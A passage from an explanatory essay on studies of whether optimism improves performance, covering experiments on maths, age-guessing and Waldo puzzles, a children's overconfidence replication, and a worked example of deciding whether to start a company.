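| Maths, online again | 38.4% | 45.0% | 64.7% and 50.1% |
| Finding Waldo, out of 12 | 5.57 | 5.29 | 8.14 and 6.08 |

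On the four tests with percentage scores, people expected optimism to raise scores by 12 to 29 points. The optimists' actual scores ranged from 3 points above the pessimists' to nearly 7 points below. The largest deficit was statistically significant until the researchers controlled for scores on the practice round, so the pessimists in that experiment were probably already better at maths. People's predictions were no more accurate when the researchers told them exactly how optimistic each group had been.

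In the Waldo test, people could search for as long as they liked, and optimism did clearly affect how long they searched. The optimists searched for 15.0 minutes on average and the pessimists for 12.4. But the optimists solved only about a quarter of a puzzle more on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Confidence may still help in some cases, despite these results. The age test had about fifty people in each group, so it could easily have missed a real benefit of a few points, though not one as large as people expected. The tests also weren't much like a long illness or a leap in the Alps, where a moment's hesitation can be fatal. They are better evidence about people's *beliefs* about optimism. In every test, people greatly overestimated how much it helps.

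In a summary for general readers, Tenney, Logg and Moore suggest why. Optimism often precedes success, so people can easily think that optimism causes it. Confident students get better marks, but many of them are confident because they know the material. Their confidence is evidence that they will do well, even if it doesn't help them do so.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues later found a similar illusion in children. In *Does Overconfidence Really Confer Adaptive Benefits to Children's Learning?*, they repeated an earlier study with thirty children aged six to eight. As before, very overconfident children's performance held up better over a memory task than other children's. The researchers attributed this to how the study sorted children into groups and to regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusual score to be followed by a more ordinary one. For example, a child who is unlucky in the first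 round will score below her own prediction and so look overconfident. Her luck will probably improve in the next round, making it seem that overconfidence helped.

Such mistakes matter to anyone who wants to choose a belief for its effects. Suppose a woman is thinking of starting a company. She would gain 1 if it succeeded and lose 1 if it failed, so she needs a better than even chance of success, and on her evidence the chance is 0.4. If making herself confident would raise that chance by 12 percentage points, roughly what people expected it to add to a maths score, starting the company would be worth 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. If it would add only one point, as it did in the first maths test, starting would be worth 0.41 − 0.59 = −0.18, and she should keep her job. She therefore has to estimate the gain before she makes herself confident.
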